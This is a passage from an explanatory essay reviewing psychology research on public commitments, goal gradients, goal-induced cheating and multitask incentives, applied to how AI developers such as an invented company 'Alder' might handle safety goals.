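The last experiment measured the feeling of completeness that is supposed to reduce effort. Law students either read out their career intentions to a small group or rated pictures of landscapes, and then marked on a line how much they felt like a jurist at that moment. Those who had read out their intentions felt more like jurists. This supports the theory, but the experiment didn't measure whether they then worked less, and the first three experiments didn't measure how complete anyone felt. So no single experiment tested whether being noticed makes people feel more complete and therefore do less.

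The finding became far better known than four small experiments would normally justify. Ohio State University mentions a TED talk with more than six million views that advises people to keep quiet about their goals. Klein objects that such advice oversimplifies one article, whose results run counter to most research in the field. Direct replications are hard to find. Glessmer, in *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?*, looked for later research and found related studies but no clear answer. In one, Lalot and colleagues (2019) found that people who saw themselves as green generally had stronger intentions to act green. The link disappeared among people who had already done a lot for the environment and whose values had majority support. That fits self-completion theory, but the study measured intentions rather than behavior.

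### Choosing not to promise

These experiments all compare people who have a goal, but publicity can also affect whether people set one. Sean Munson and colleagues studied this in a walking programme for people with obesity. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, it aimed to recruit 165 participants, who wore a pedometer for about 14 weeks and received a new step target each week. Participants could commit to meeting the target on a certain number of days. One group's commitments stayed private. A second group's were posted on Facebook and emailed to three friends, and a third group's were shared the same way, along with the previous week's result.

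In the University of Michigan's *Committing to exercise*, participants made a commitment in 88% of weeks when it was private, 78% when it was public, and 77% when both the commitment and the result were public. Having to publish the result as well made almost no further difference, so the announcement itself seems to have put people off. Friends offered to walk with those who did announce, mind their children or lend them a dog. According to the paper, this support may have helped participants to walk more, by about half a mile a day on average.

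Publicity made the students in Amsterdam promise more, but it made people in the walking programme less likely to promise anything. Both effects could come from wanting to look good. The students had to name a number, and a high one looked ambitious. The walkers could stay silent, which was safer than promising and failing. AI developers can usually stay silent too, but when the White House asks the leading developers to sign the same document, a refusal may also become public.

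Success rates are harder to interpret when companies avoid publicly setting goals they might miss. Suppose a company would privately set ten safety goals and reach six. If all goals had to be public, it might set only the seven it felt surest of and reach five. Its success rate would rise from 60% to 71%, even though it would reach one fewer goal.

### Sticking to a bad plan

Pressure to be consistent holds people to bad plans as well as good ones. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw studied what he called escalation of commitment, in which people put more money or effort into a failing course of action, partly because they chose it themselves. Stopping would mean admitting that the choice was wrong, so they continue in the hope of proving it right.

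Suppose that Alder, the invented developer, announces that it will protect its next model mainly with a new filter. By April, its testers can get past the filter in every language they try, and the engineers want to drop it and retrain the model. The executives who presented the filter at a conference double the filter team instead. Alder would appear to outsiders to be keeping its word, even though the engineers' plan would make the public safer.

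A promise about a result, such as keeping harmful answers below a stated rate, avoids some of the consistency pressure because it leaves the company free to change its method. But companies also face that pressure to meet the release dates they announce. If tests go badly in the week before a launch, more people will remember the release date than the safety promise.

One remedy is to schedule a review at which people can revise the goal, but there is little evidence on how well this works. Epton and colleagues found only 12 tests that combined a goal with a later review. The effect on general performance was 0.17, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.40. This estimate doesn't measure whether a review gets people out of a failing plan.

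### Can these results be reconciled?

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in what the audience learned. In the German experiments, the audience learned little beyond the intention itself. The students in the second and third experiments thought the later task belonged to a separate study, so they had no reason to expect anyone to compare what they had said with what they did. They got recognition for stating an intention without being accountable for acting on it, whereas people who report their progress get recognition only for what they have done.

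This would also explain the result in Amsterdam. If people work harder because they have to show their results, all the students there already had that motive, and showing the goal as well would add nothing. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggested that the harm might disappear if people stated their intentions precisely enough for an audience to check. The drop in women's scores remains unexplained and may be due to chance.

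The type of goal probably matters too. The students in that experiment were only moving sliders, so they had no identity to complete. The results for grades are harder to explain this way, because many students care deeply about grades and telling the right person still seemed to help. Perhaps this is because nothing else can replace a particular grade. A student who wants to feel like a psychologist can study statistics, attend a lecture or talk about Freud, and if one of these makes her feel complete enough, she can skip the others. Gollwitzer and colleagues expected their effect to extend to any goal that people can reach by several routes.

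The listener's status explains less. It fits the slider experiment well, but the experimenters in Germany presumably had higher status than the students whose effort fell after the experimenters took notice of their goals. A respected listener may help only when people expect that listener to judge what they do next. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied both whether the goal was tied to an identity and whether the audience would check later.

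### A company with a reputation for safety

Suppose journalists and customers often describe Alder as "safety-focused", and its staff badly want to deserve that description. In March, Alder announces that it will build a large team to study deception by AI models, and the coverage is favorable. What should we expect to happen to the team?

Cialdini's account predicts that Alder will hire the researchers, because a company that sees itself as careful will act accordingly. Self-completion theory predicts the opposite, because the coverage gives Alder's staff some of what they wanted from the plan and makes the hiring less urgent. This risk is greatest for a company that cares a lot about being safe, since being noticed made no difference to students who didn't want the identity. It is also greater when the plan is vague and has many substitutes. If Alder never hires the team, its staff can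 still feel that they work for a safety company by publishing a paper, sponsoring a conference or announcing another plan.

The effect of the announcement probably depends on what follows it. If Alder gives no date and nobody asks about the team again, the announcement will probably do little to raise the chance that the team exists in a year, and may lower it. If Alder has to report every quarter to someone whose opinion it values on how many researchers it has hired, going public should help. The second prediction is safer because it rests on many more studies than the first, which depends heavily on results from 168 students.

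The experiment in Amsterdam suggests that Alder will also announce a bigger team than it would have planned in private. If it promises 30 researchers and hires 15, critics will call this a failure, but without the announcement it might have aimed for 20 and still hired 15. An outsider would need Alder's internal plan from before March and its record on similar plans it never announced to judge whether the announcement changed anything.

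It would also help to know who at Alder felt the praise. In the experiments, the same student received the recognition and had to do the work. At a company, the chief executive may give the interviews while a manager does the hiring. That manager may feel neither satisfaction from the praise nor much pressure to live up to it. Both theories would then predict a smaller effect than they do for individuals.

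## Does effort rise as a goal comes closer?

Many safety goals take months or years to reach, and people rarely work equally hard all the way. In 1932 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed the goal gradient, the tendency to work harder as a goal gets closer, and he soon tested it on rats. He built a straight runway with electrical contacts that timed each rat over each six-foot section. The rats ran faster as they got closer to the food at the end.

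The effect was harder to find in people. Jang, Urminsky and Goswami (2023), in *Impatient to Receive or Impatient to Achieve*, mention early experiments that measured how fast people walked towards food or money, and how hard they pulled on an apparatus to smoke a cigarette, but detected no gradient in either case. Better evidence came decades later from a study in a café.

### Coffee and songs

Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) studied a loyalty card at a university café. Customers got a stamp for each coffee they bought, and ten stamps earned a free coffee. Each stamp secretly carried a serial number, which let the researchers work out when the customer bought each coffee. On 949 completed cards, the average gap between purchases shrank by 0.7 days, or 20%, from the first gap to the last. The average card took 24.6 days to fill, about five days less than it would have taken at the starting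 pace.

The 110 customers who went on to fill a second card slowed down when they started it, which suggests that they hadn't sped up on the first card simply because they were getting hooked on coffee. The gap between purchases was about 2.1 days at the end of the first card and 3.1 days at the start of the second, almost the same as at the start of the first. Then they sped up again. Another 42 customers, who received a flat $20 for taking part, carried a card that earned no free coffee. They bought coffee more and more slowly.

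The same paper also reports a gradient in a task closer to work. A music software company offered a $25 Amazon certificate to anyone who rated 51 songs on its website. Rating a song took about four minutes, during which the same 30-second clip played repeatedly. As members got closer to a certificate, they visited more often, rated more songs per visit and were less likely to stop. Of the 473 visits, 80 ended when the member had no songs counted towards the next certificate, and only one ended when the member had a single song left to rate.

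Completed cards exaggerate the effect somewhat, because a customer who lost interest after six coffees never handed a card in. The researchers bought back 73 unfinished cards and found that purchases on them did not speed up. But selection can't explain the whole effect, because the same customers slowed down when they moved from one card to the next, and the analysis of when members stopped rating songs included people who never earned a certificate.

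### The share that remains

Kivetz and colleagues argue that effort depends on the share of the original distance that remains, rather than on the number of steps left. If a goal takes r steps in total and someone has done n of them, then

share left = (r − n) / r

The share of the distance remaining starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the goal. To test whether this share affects effort, the researchers randomly gave 108 customers one of two cards. One had ten empty spaces. The other had twelve spaces, two of them already stamped, which the café described as an offer to anyone who joined.

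| | Ten-stamp card | Twelve-stamp card, two stamps given |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases needed | 10 | 10 |
| Share left at the start | 10/10 = 100% | 10/12 = 83% |
| Share left after five purchases | 5/10 = 50% | 5/12 = 42% |
| Median days to fill the card | 15 | 10 |
| Average days to fill the card | 15.6 | 12.7 |

Both groups had to buy ten coffees to earn a free one. The twelve-stamp card came with two stamps already filled in, which gave customers only illusory progress, but they filled their cards faster. The statistical evidence from this one experiment is modest, since chance alone would produce a difference this large nearly one time in twenty.

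In *The Endowed Progress Effect*, Nunes and Drèze (2006) independently found the same effect, including at a car wash. When they turned an eight-step task into a ten-step task with two steps already complete, people were more likely to finish and finished sooner.

A company could do this with a list of safety measures. Suppose Alder plans ten new measures but publishes a roadmap of twelve, including two it adopted last year. Its staff might work a little faster. But the roadmap would be 17% complete on the day it came out, and a reader who saw only that percentage would think Alder had made progress since announcing the goal.

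### Wanting the reward or wanting to be finished

Being near a goal usually means being near a reward too, and people value a reward more when it comes sooner. Jang and colleagues separated the two by offering 165 online workers a series of choices between small paid tasks. Each task had an approval date, when workers would learn whether their work had qualified and for how much, and a separate date for payment.

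When two tasks had the same pay and payment date, 90% of people chose the one with the earlier approval date. Many also accepted later payment to get earlier approval. When both tasks were approved on the same day, only 15% chose the one that paid two days later, but 52% chose it when its approval came a week earlier.

The researchers explain this with a model that discounts a reward twice, once for each day until the goal is complete and once for each day until the money arrives:

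value = reward × G^(days to completion) × P^(days to payment)

Suppose G and P are both 0.99. If a task is approved today and pays a dollar in 11 days, that dollar is worth 0.99^11, or about 90 cents, to the worker now. If a task is approved in 8 days and pays a dollar in 9, that dollar is worth 0.99^17, or about 84 cents. The worker prefers the first task even though it pays later, but would prefer the second if only the payment date mattered.

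These workers were choosing between tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have worked harder on one than the other. They may also just have disliked waiting for news. Still, *Can't Wait to Pay* similarly reports that people were more impatient when the sooner option let them close a goal, and would accept less money to do so.

The benefit of a safety measure may be an accident that never happens, which nobody can look forward to as they would a free coffee. If finishing is rewarding in itself, staff may still push to complete the measure. But they can get that reward even if the measure they finish doesn't work.

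### Slack in the middle

Bonezzi, Brendl and De Angelis (2011), in *Stuck in the middle*, argue that motivation can be high at the start, fall to its lowest about halfway to a goal and then rise again. They explain this by suggesting that people first measure progress from where they began and later from the finish.

Someone with nine essays to proofread doubles the number she has done when she finishes the second, and halves the number left when she finishes the eighth. The fifth adds only a quarter to the number done and removes only a fifth of the number left, so it seems to achieve little by either measure.

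The researchers tested this with nine essays, according to Kellogg Insight, the magazine of the business school where two of them worked. Some volunteers saw a row of nine icons that lost one with each essay, which drew attention to the work left. They did better as they went along. Others saw a row that gained an icon with each essay, and mostly did worse as they went along. Volunteers who saw only which essay they were on did best near the beginning and the end. The usual goal gradient may therefore depend on people focusing on how much work is left, as a nearly full stamp card encourages them to do.

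People can also follow their own standards less carefully in the middle of a task. In an experiment by Maferima Touré-Tillery and Ayelet Fishbach, described in Chicago Booth Review (2014), participants proofread ten passages. Before each one, they privately flipped a coin to decide whether they would get a short or long version. About half reported getting the short version for the first, second and tenth passages, as honest flipping would produce. About 70% did for the sixth and seventh. If the coins were fair, roughly two in five of the people who should have got the long version of those two passages lied.

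Participants in another experiment cut out five shapes and were less careful with the middle ones. In *The End Justifies the Means, but Only in the Middle*, Toure-Tillery and Fishbach (2012) explain that people see the first and last actions in a series as better evidence of what they are like. They also found that the motivation to keep to standards follows a different pattern from the motivation to reach the end, so someone can hurry towards a goal while doing the work less and less carefully.

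This could matter for a promise to test every new model. The first model after the promise will get attention from journalists, and staff may feel that how they test it defines the company. The fifth of nine models released that year is more likely to get a shortened test. However, a company often doesn't know which model in a series will be the last, so the return to high standards at the end may never come.

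### What happens at the finish line

Heath, Larrick and Wu propose that people treat a goal as a line between success and loss, which can also explain why effort might rise before the goal and drop after it. Collins's *Reference dependence* quotes their example of Sally and Trish, who usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally sets a goal of 31 and Trish a goal of 39. Both stop, exhausted, after 35, so Sally has succeeded and Trish has failed with the same amount of exercise.

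The theory also assumes that losses weigh more than equal gains, and that each sit-up matters less the further it is from the goal. For example, suppose that being x sit-ups short feels as bad as 2√x and being x over feels as good as √x. The numbers are invented, but the curve has the shape the theory assumes.

| Trish's next sit-up | What changes | Gain in value |
|---|---|---|
| 15th | 25 short to 24 short | 0.20 |
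| 36th | 4 short to 3 short | 0.54 |
| 39th | 1 short to reaching the goal | 2.00 |
| 40th | Reaching the goal to 1 over | 1.00 |
| 41st | 1 over to 2 over | 0.41 |

Each sit-up is worth more to Trish than the last until she reaches 39, and after that the value falls quickly. Sally would gain only 0.24 from a 36th sit-up, less than half of what Trish would gain from hers, because Sally is already four past her goal. Some psychologists doubt that losses generally weigh more than gains, but the rise and fall in the table would appear even if they didn't, because the curve flattens with distance from the goal.

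Data from outside the laboratory fit this pattern. Von Rechenberg and colleagues (2016) found that people's activity on a question-and-answer website rose gradually in the days before they earned a badge for contributing, peaked on the day they earned it, and fell most sharply the day after. *Goals as Reference Points in Marathon Running* found that runners were noticeably more satisfied when they just made their target time than when they just missed it.

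A company that promises 20 outside tests of a model has good reason to finish all 20 but much less reason to run another, even if the last one reveals something worrying.

People may also ease off before the finish. Fishbach and Dhar (2005), in *Goals as Excuses or Guides*, found in four studies that perceived progress towards one goal frees people to pursue others that conflict with it. Both this finding and the goal gradient can hold, because the café customers had only one card to fill, while someone with several goals can take progress on one as permission to turn to another. After publishing a good safety framework, Alder's executives might feel they have earned a faster launch.

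### Which safety goals have a finish?

The formula for the share left works only if the goal has a fixed end point, people can see how far they have come, and the steps count roughly equally. Stamp cards meet all three conditions. Kivetz and colleagues expected the gradient to be harder to detect in more complicated schemes, such as airline schemes, where customers can choose between rewards and change their minds. Researchers can't calculate the distance to a goal without knowing which goal the customer is pursuing.

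Uneven progress may also discourage people directly. In a Duke University dissertation, Paek (2024) reports that people felt less accomplished and were more likely to quit when their progress was unsteady, even when they got equally far in the same time. Progress in research is often unsteady. For example, a team may have three months of failed experiments and then get a result in a week.

| Safety goal | Fixed end point | Visible progress | Equal steps |
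|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report by 1 March | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| Run 20 outside tests on a new model | Yes | Yes | Roughly, if the tests are similar |
| Hire an auditor by 31 December | Yes | Partly | No, the contract is most of it |
| Find a reliable way to detect deception by models | Not a known one | Hard to judge | No |
| Keep the risk of serious harm low | None | No | No steps to count |

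A team that has written eight of a report's ten chapters knows it has 20% left, but a team trying to keep risk low never gets closer to finishing, so the goal gradient doesn't increase its effort at any point. After eight months of keeping risk low, the team has to do the same work again in the ninth, and the next model may make that work harder. The better the team does, the fewer visible results it has.

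The team's goal also competes with goals that, unlike it, have an end point. Jang and colleagues cite research in which people put money towards the credit card they had almost paid off, even when this went against their financial interest. They also cite work in which people considered finishing a project more important, relative to other concerns, when it was nearly done. For the same reason, people may put more effort into a model that is two weeks from release, just when the safety team is asking for more time.

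A company can supplement a goal that has no end point with one that does, for instance by promising a quarterly report on its risks. Effort should then rise before each report is due, though more of it may go into writing the report than into reducing the risks. Interim deadlines add more end points, but also more chances to fail early. Sharif and Shu (2019), in *Nudging persistence after failure through emergency reserves*, note that missing an early subgoal can make people less committed to the whole goal or lead them to give it up.

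### Predictions for companies

If the goal gradient applies to companies, work on a safety goal with a deadline should increase as the deadline approaches. But that increase would be weak evidence for the goal gradient, since procrastination produces the same pattern. The café customers had no deadline and sped up as they needed fewer stamps. A better test would use a report with ten similar chapters and no due date. If the goal gradient applies, the later chapters should take less time than the earlier ones. Practice could also explain that, so the researcher would need to look at the team's next report. Its first chapter should go quickly if practice was the reason, but slowly again if the goal gradient was.

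Effort should also drop after a goal is reached. If another goal follows, effort should fall to roughly where it started and then rise again. The café customers who sped up most on their first card were also quicker to start a second and more likely to finish it, so less activity in the month after a big safety report doesn't necessarily mean that the company has lost interest. If no goal follows the report, the theory doesn't predict that effort will recover. Staff hours would be the best measure of these changes, but outsiders could compare how many safety tests a company publishes in the months before and after a deadline.

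Finally, effort should weaken when the end point moves away. Suppose Alder has completed eight of ten planned measures, so 20% remains. Its next model turns out to have new abilities, so Alder adds six measures, and now 8 of 16 remain, or 50%. The staff have lost none of their work, but under the formula they are as far from the goal as they were after five of the original ten.

Direct tests of this are hard to find. The nearest evidence concerns dates that feel like a fresh start, such as a birthday. UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which people already working on a goal slacked off before such a date because they expected to make up for it afterwards, but they didn't. A new deadline might lead a team to slack off for the same reason.

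Data from companies would be hard to interpret, because companies probably move the targets they are already behind on. A fair test would need targets that moved for reasons unrelated to the team's progress, such as a change in the law. Even if moving the end point slows people down, Alder may be right to add the six measures, because the original ten were for a less dangerous model.

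## What happens when success is hard to measure and self-reported?

AI developers mostly judge for themselves whether they have met their safety goals, unlike the participants in most of the experiments described so far. They can therefore claim to have met a goal without making their models safer, either by reporting a success that didn't happen or by choosing a measure that is easier to improve than safety itself.

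### Nine words in a minute

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, tested how often people falsely report success. In each of seven rounds, 154 students had one minute to make as many words as they could from a new set of seven letters. The researchers told one group only to do their best and gave another a goal of nine words per round, which only about one in ten people had reached in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they met it.

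Afterwards, the students checked their own work with a Scrabble dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made at least nine valid words. The experimenters left the room, and the students put their workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes. Those with a paid goal took their earnings from an envelope of dollar bills and returned the rest. The students didn't know that an extra round had used different letters for each person, which let the researchers match every workbook to its answer sheet.

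| | Do your best | Goal | Goal with $2 a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Average valid words per round | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Students who made nine words, average round | 12.0% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Students who said they had, average round | 13.5% | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| Students who overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Overstatements after exactly eight valid words | 4 of 27 | 10 of 29 | 16 of 33 |

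Most students were honest, but having a goal made them at least twice as likely to overstate a result. Students with goals overstated mainly when they had just missed. Those who overstated in some rounds and admitted missing in others averaged 7.5 words in the overstated rounds and 5.0 in the honest ones. Students with a paid goal claimed success about half the time when they had made eight words.

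Schweitzer and his co-authors had predicted this for two reasons. A small lie is easier to justify than a big one, and a narrow miss hurts more, just as missing a flight by two minutes feels worse than missing it by two hours. The students also seem to have wanted a justification for taking money, since only one took a dollar without claiming to have earned it.

Some of the false claims were probably mistakes. A student with eight valid words may have counted a name as the ninth. But the students asked to do their best could make the same mistake, and they overstated only 15% of their eight-word rounds. So the goal probably explains much of the difference, whether it made students lie or just check the ninth word less carefully.

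The self-reports also made goals look more useful than they were. The unpaid goal raised the real success rate by one percentage point, which could easily be chance, but it raised the reported rate by about four points.

The evidence on unpaid goals is weak. The increase in overstatement was barely statistically significant, even on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass because it counts only differences in the expected direction. The students were also anonymous, and someone else set their goals. Schweitzer and colleagues note that goals may not increase cheating much when people are accountable for their results, and that self-set goals may work differently.

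### The "Goals Gone Wild" dispute

Five years later, two of the same researchers, Ordóñez and Schweitzer, made a much broader argument with colleagues in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009). They argued that managers and scholars had over-prescribed goals, which should carry a warning label like a strong medicine. In their view, goals narrow people's attention, push them to take risks, encourage cheating and interfere with learning.

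Many of their examples are business disasters. In the early 1990s, the retailer Sears gave its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and the staff charged customers for unnecessary repairs. In the late 1960s, Ford set out to build the Pinto, a car that would weigh under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000, on a tight deadline. Managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed. The Pinto met its goals, but it could catch fire when hit from behind.

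CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild* reports that Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who had developed goal-setting theory, accused the critics of relying on anecdotes and told them to stop acting as "reporters with an axe to grind". They accepted the result of the word game but asked whether it was typical. They pointed out that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals.

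In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues agreed that the result wasn't typical, but said this was because so few researchers had given people a chance to cheat. They also gave more anecdotes, including one about General Motors. In 2002 the company had 28.2% of the American market and set a goal of 29%. Its executives wore pins with the number 29. To reach the goal, the company offered more interest-free loans and lost money on the cars it sold.

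Locke and Latham were right about the anecdotes. A list of failures can't show that targets caused them, because nearly every large company sets targets, including the successful ones. General Motors filed for bankruptcy in June 2009, but we can't tell from the story how much the pins and the loans contributed.

The criticism that goals narrow attention is better supported, because it rests partly on experiments. In a 1990 experiment, Barry Staw and Robert Boettger asked students to correct a college brochure paragraph that contained grammatical errors and obvious content errors. Students told to do their best were more likely to fix both kinds than students whose goal mentioned only one. In another experiment, people choosing stocks had difficult goals for both quantity and quality, and they sacrificed quality. Ordóñez and colleagues suggest that people favour whichever goal is easier to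 reach and measure.

The critics are also right that evidence is missing. A typical experiment on goals has one task and an experimenter who counts the results, so it can't detect neglect of other tasks or false reporting. But without that evidence, the critics had no good basis for saying that the harm outweighs the benefit in many situations, since hardly anyone had measured both in the same place.

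### Do goals usually lead to cheating?

Later research has addressed Locke and Latham's question about whether the word game was typical. *What Causes Unethical Behavior?* (Belle and Cantarelli, 2017), a meta-analysis of 137 experiments, found that challenging performance goals and time pressure both increase unethical behaviour. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, people solving anagrams claimed more words they hadn't made when their pay depended on hitting a target than when they earned a fixed amount per word or competed for a bonus. They were about equally productive under all three systems.

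Other experiments found little or no effect. Keith (2018) repeated and extended an American experiment with 101 participants, some of whom had goals that rose from round to round, and did not find the expected effects on unethical behaviour. In *Managing in the new normal*, an experiment on remote work, people lied more in the second session than in the first, but the type of goal made no difference. In *The effect of performance goals and evaluation standard on cheating* (Fritz, González Cruz and colleagues, 2026), encouraging students to try to appear competent in an aptitude test had inconsistent effects on cheating across two preregistered experiments with 491 students in total.

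*Goal-Based Systems and Cheating* (Chao and Larkin, 2017, revised 2026) may best explain this mixture. Chao and Larkin separated the parts of a typical goal system and found that a target alone caused very little cheating. Cheating rose substantially when they paid people more for success or framed the goal as a comparison with others. Frontier AI developers have both incentives. They compete for customers and staff partly on their reputation for safety, and a company such as Anthropic earns money from the models whose risks it assesses.

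All of these findings come from a field with serious problems. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, collected 286 test results from 99 articles. About two-thirds of the results were statistically significant. From their pattern, he estimated that researchers had probably got significant results in only about 8% of all the tests they ran, including unpublished ones. About 38% of the published significant studies would produce a significant result again if repeated exactly. The articles all appeared before 2019, so newer work may be better.

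Cheating is also hard to tell from error. In a pilot study, Fritz and her co-authors asked students to copy their time and number of moves from a puzzle website. About 15% reported better figures than the site had recorded, but 12% reported worse ones, which nobody would do to cheat. An auditor who finds one mistake in the company's favour in a safety report has the same difficulty, but ten mistakes that all favour the company would be suspicious.

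Setting learning goals may help. *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (Welsh, Bush and colleagues, 2019) reports lab and field studies in which learning goals reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance. A team whose goal is to compare five ways of detecting deception can meet that goal even if it reports that four of them failed.

### Ten days of work

A company can report every number truthfully and still do harm by choosing the wrong ones. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the standard model of this problem in 1991. In their model, a worker divides her effort between several tasks, and her employer can measure only some of them. Rewarding a measured task makes her work harder on it, but it also means she gives up more reward for each hour she spends on the others. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid for test scores may spend less time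 on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

Suppose that a safety engineer at Alder, the invented developer, has ten days before a model's release. She can run standard safety tests, one per day, which Alder counts and publishes, or she can investigate whether those tests would catch a dangerous model, which nobody counts. Her first day on each task gives her 10 points of satisfaction, her second 9, her third 8, and so on, so without any reward she spends five days on each.

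Now Alder announces a target for the number of tests, and each test earns her praise worth 4 points. Her seventh day of testing is worth 4 + 4 = 8 points, as much as her third day of investigating. An eighth day of testing would be worth only 7, so she tests for seven days and investigates for three. If the praise is worth 10 points instead, even her tenth day of testing is worth 11, more than her first day of investigating, so she spends all ten days testing.

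Suppose also that safety depends on the two tasks multiplied together, because tests help only if they are good and someone runs them.

| Reward per test | Days testing (published) | Days investigating (not counted) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 × 3 = 21 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 × 0 = 0 |

The published number doubles while safety falls to nothing. The engineer hasn't lied or been lazy at any point.

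The result depends on the assumptions. If safety were the sum of the two tasks, it would be 10 in every row and the reward would do no harm. If the reward made her work 14 days instead of 10, she might do more testing without giving up much investigating. The model is most worrying when each task is less useful without the other and people are already working as much as they can, as they often are just before a release.

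Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer is sometimes better off not rewarding the measured task at all. An employer can also give the two tasks to different people. Alder could have one team run the tests and another look for faults in them, so that nobody has to neglect finding faults to do well at running tests.

### Would a promise of honesty help?

To reduce false reporting, a company could ask the people who write its safety reports to swear that the reports are accurate. A trial by Janis Zickfeld and colleagues, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024), provides good evidence that this can work. In the trial, 21,506 people in Britain and America played a game in which they reported their income for tax and could keep more money by lying. Most first took one of 21 oaths that expert researchers had proposed and selected, while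 a comparison group took none.

Ten of the 21 oath wordings clearly raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect. Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which wordings would work best, though the experts came closer. A company that writes its own oath therefore shouldn't assume that its wording will be effective.

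Weaker reminders of honesty have done badly when retested. A well-known 2008 study found that people cheated less after trying to list the Ten Commandments, but 19 laboratories repeated it with 4,674 participants and could not reproduce the result, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*.

The participants in the tax game knew their income, so they knew whether they were lying. Someone writing a safety report may believe the model is safe enough because everyone around her wants it to be, and if she is wrong, an oath to tell the truth won't correct her mistake. The participants also took their oath shortly before they reported, whereas a company may publicly promise transparency years before the report that tests that promise.

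### When researchers change the goal

Medicine has a system for catching people who redefine success. Before a clinical trial starts, researchers are supposed to register publicly what they will measure, such as deaths within a year. Without this rule, they could measure many things and report the ones that came out well. If a useless drug is tested on 20 unrelated outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck, the chance that at least one does is

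1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

In a project called COMPare, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked how well the system worked. They took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared the published outcomes with those the researchers had specified in advance. On average, researchers correctly reported 76% of a trial's main outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without saying they were new. The team found discrepancies that called for a letter of correction in 58 trials, and the journals published only 23 of these letters.

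Not all of this was cheating. Researchers may have good reasons to change an outcome, such as a faulty measuring device, and some editors disputed the project's assessments. But the rules, which all five journals had publicly endorsed, require researchers to disclose such changes, and these researchers mostly hadn't.

AI developers would probably do worse under the same test. A registered outcome is usually much more precise than a safety commitment, and medical researchers know that anyone can look it up. Yet most of these trials contained unexplained changes that the journals had not caught. Registration helps only if somebody compares it with the published paper. In one small example, the blog post *It's Ariely time* (2024) discusses a paper that used registered experiments to test whether pledges reduce dishonesty, and presents registration as having revealed problems with the paper.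 Outside reviewers could likewise compare a developer's safety report with its original promise, if the promise was precise enough.

### What to expect from safety goals

This research suggests that companies will replace a safety aim with something easier to count. Suppose Alder wants its model never to help anyone make a biological weapon, and measures this by how many questions it refuses from a fixed list of 1,000 dangerous ones. The refusal rate should rise quickly. To find out whether the model has become safer, an outsider could write 1,000 new questions that Alder hasn't seen. If the model refuses 99% of the old questions but only 80% of the new ones, much of the apparent progress came from working on those particular questions.

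Companies may also choose goals that make their overall record look good. Ordóñez and her co-authors describe a chief executive who sets some easy goals she is sure to meet and some very hard ones she doesn't plan to meet. On average the goals seem reasonably ambitious, but none of them makes her work harder. A developer could do the same by promising both to publish a report and to solve the problem of deceptive AI.

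Companies will probably loosen their definitions of success as a deadline approaches. People tend to set more ambitious goals when they set them early. *Does goal revision undermine self‑regulation through goals?* (Kaiser, Koch and Nafziger, 2024) found this by comparing people who set a goal days before an online task with people who set one just as it began. A company that announced an ambitious goal a year ago may find it unrealistic by the time it has to report. Alder, for example, might promise outside testing "before release" and then decide in the last month that a release to 10,000 selected customers doesn't count.

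A company may change a definition in good faith, since it learns a lot about its models in a year. But if learning were the only reason for changes, some would make the goal harder, and they wouldn't cluster just before deadlines. Anyone who keeps old copies of a company's commitments can count the changes in each direction and note their dates.

Finally, companies should be more likely to misreport a near miss than a clear failure. Suppose that Alder promised to keep harmful answers below 1%, and its testers find 11 in 1,000. If they decide that two of the 11 were borderline, the rate falls to 0.9% and Alder has kept its promise. With 40 harmful answers, they would have to reclassify 31, and someone would probably object. The person who reclassifies two answers may not feel dishonest, because some answers really are borderline.

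If this happens often, published results will cluster just on the right side of companies' targets. But honest effort produces the same pattern, because people work hardest when they are just short of a goal. Having someone who doesn't know the target grade the same 1,000 answers would help distinguish honest effort from biased grading. If Alder's engineers really improved the model, the independent count should also be below ten.

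## Do companies respond to public goals as individuals do?

Nearly all the experiments described so far tested one person at a time. A safety goal at an AI company depends on a board, several executives and hundreds of engineers, most of whom didn't choose it. Researchers have also studied goals in small groups, simulated companies and real companies, though the evidence gets harder to interpret as the organisations get more realistic.

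### Goals for groups

Small groups seem to respond to goals at least as strongly as individuals do. *The effect of goal setting on group performance* (Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends, 2011) pooled experiments that compared groups with a set goal and groups with a vague one. Specific, hard goals had an effect of 0.80, with a plausible range from 0.45 to 1.15, and group goals of all kinds had an effect of 0.56. Hard goals for individuals had an effect of 0.45 in the 2017 meta-analysis, but that analysis used stricter criteria, so groups may not respond more strongly. The effect on groups was no smaller on complex tasks or on tasks where members depended on each other.

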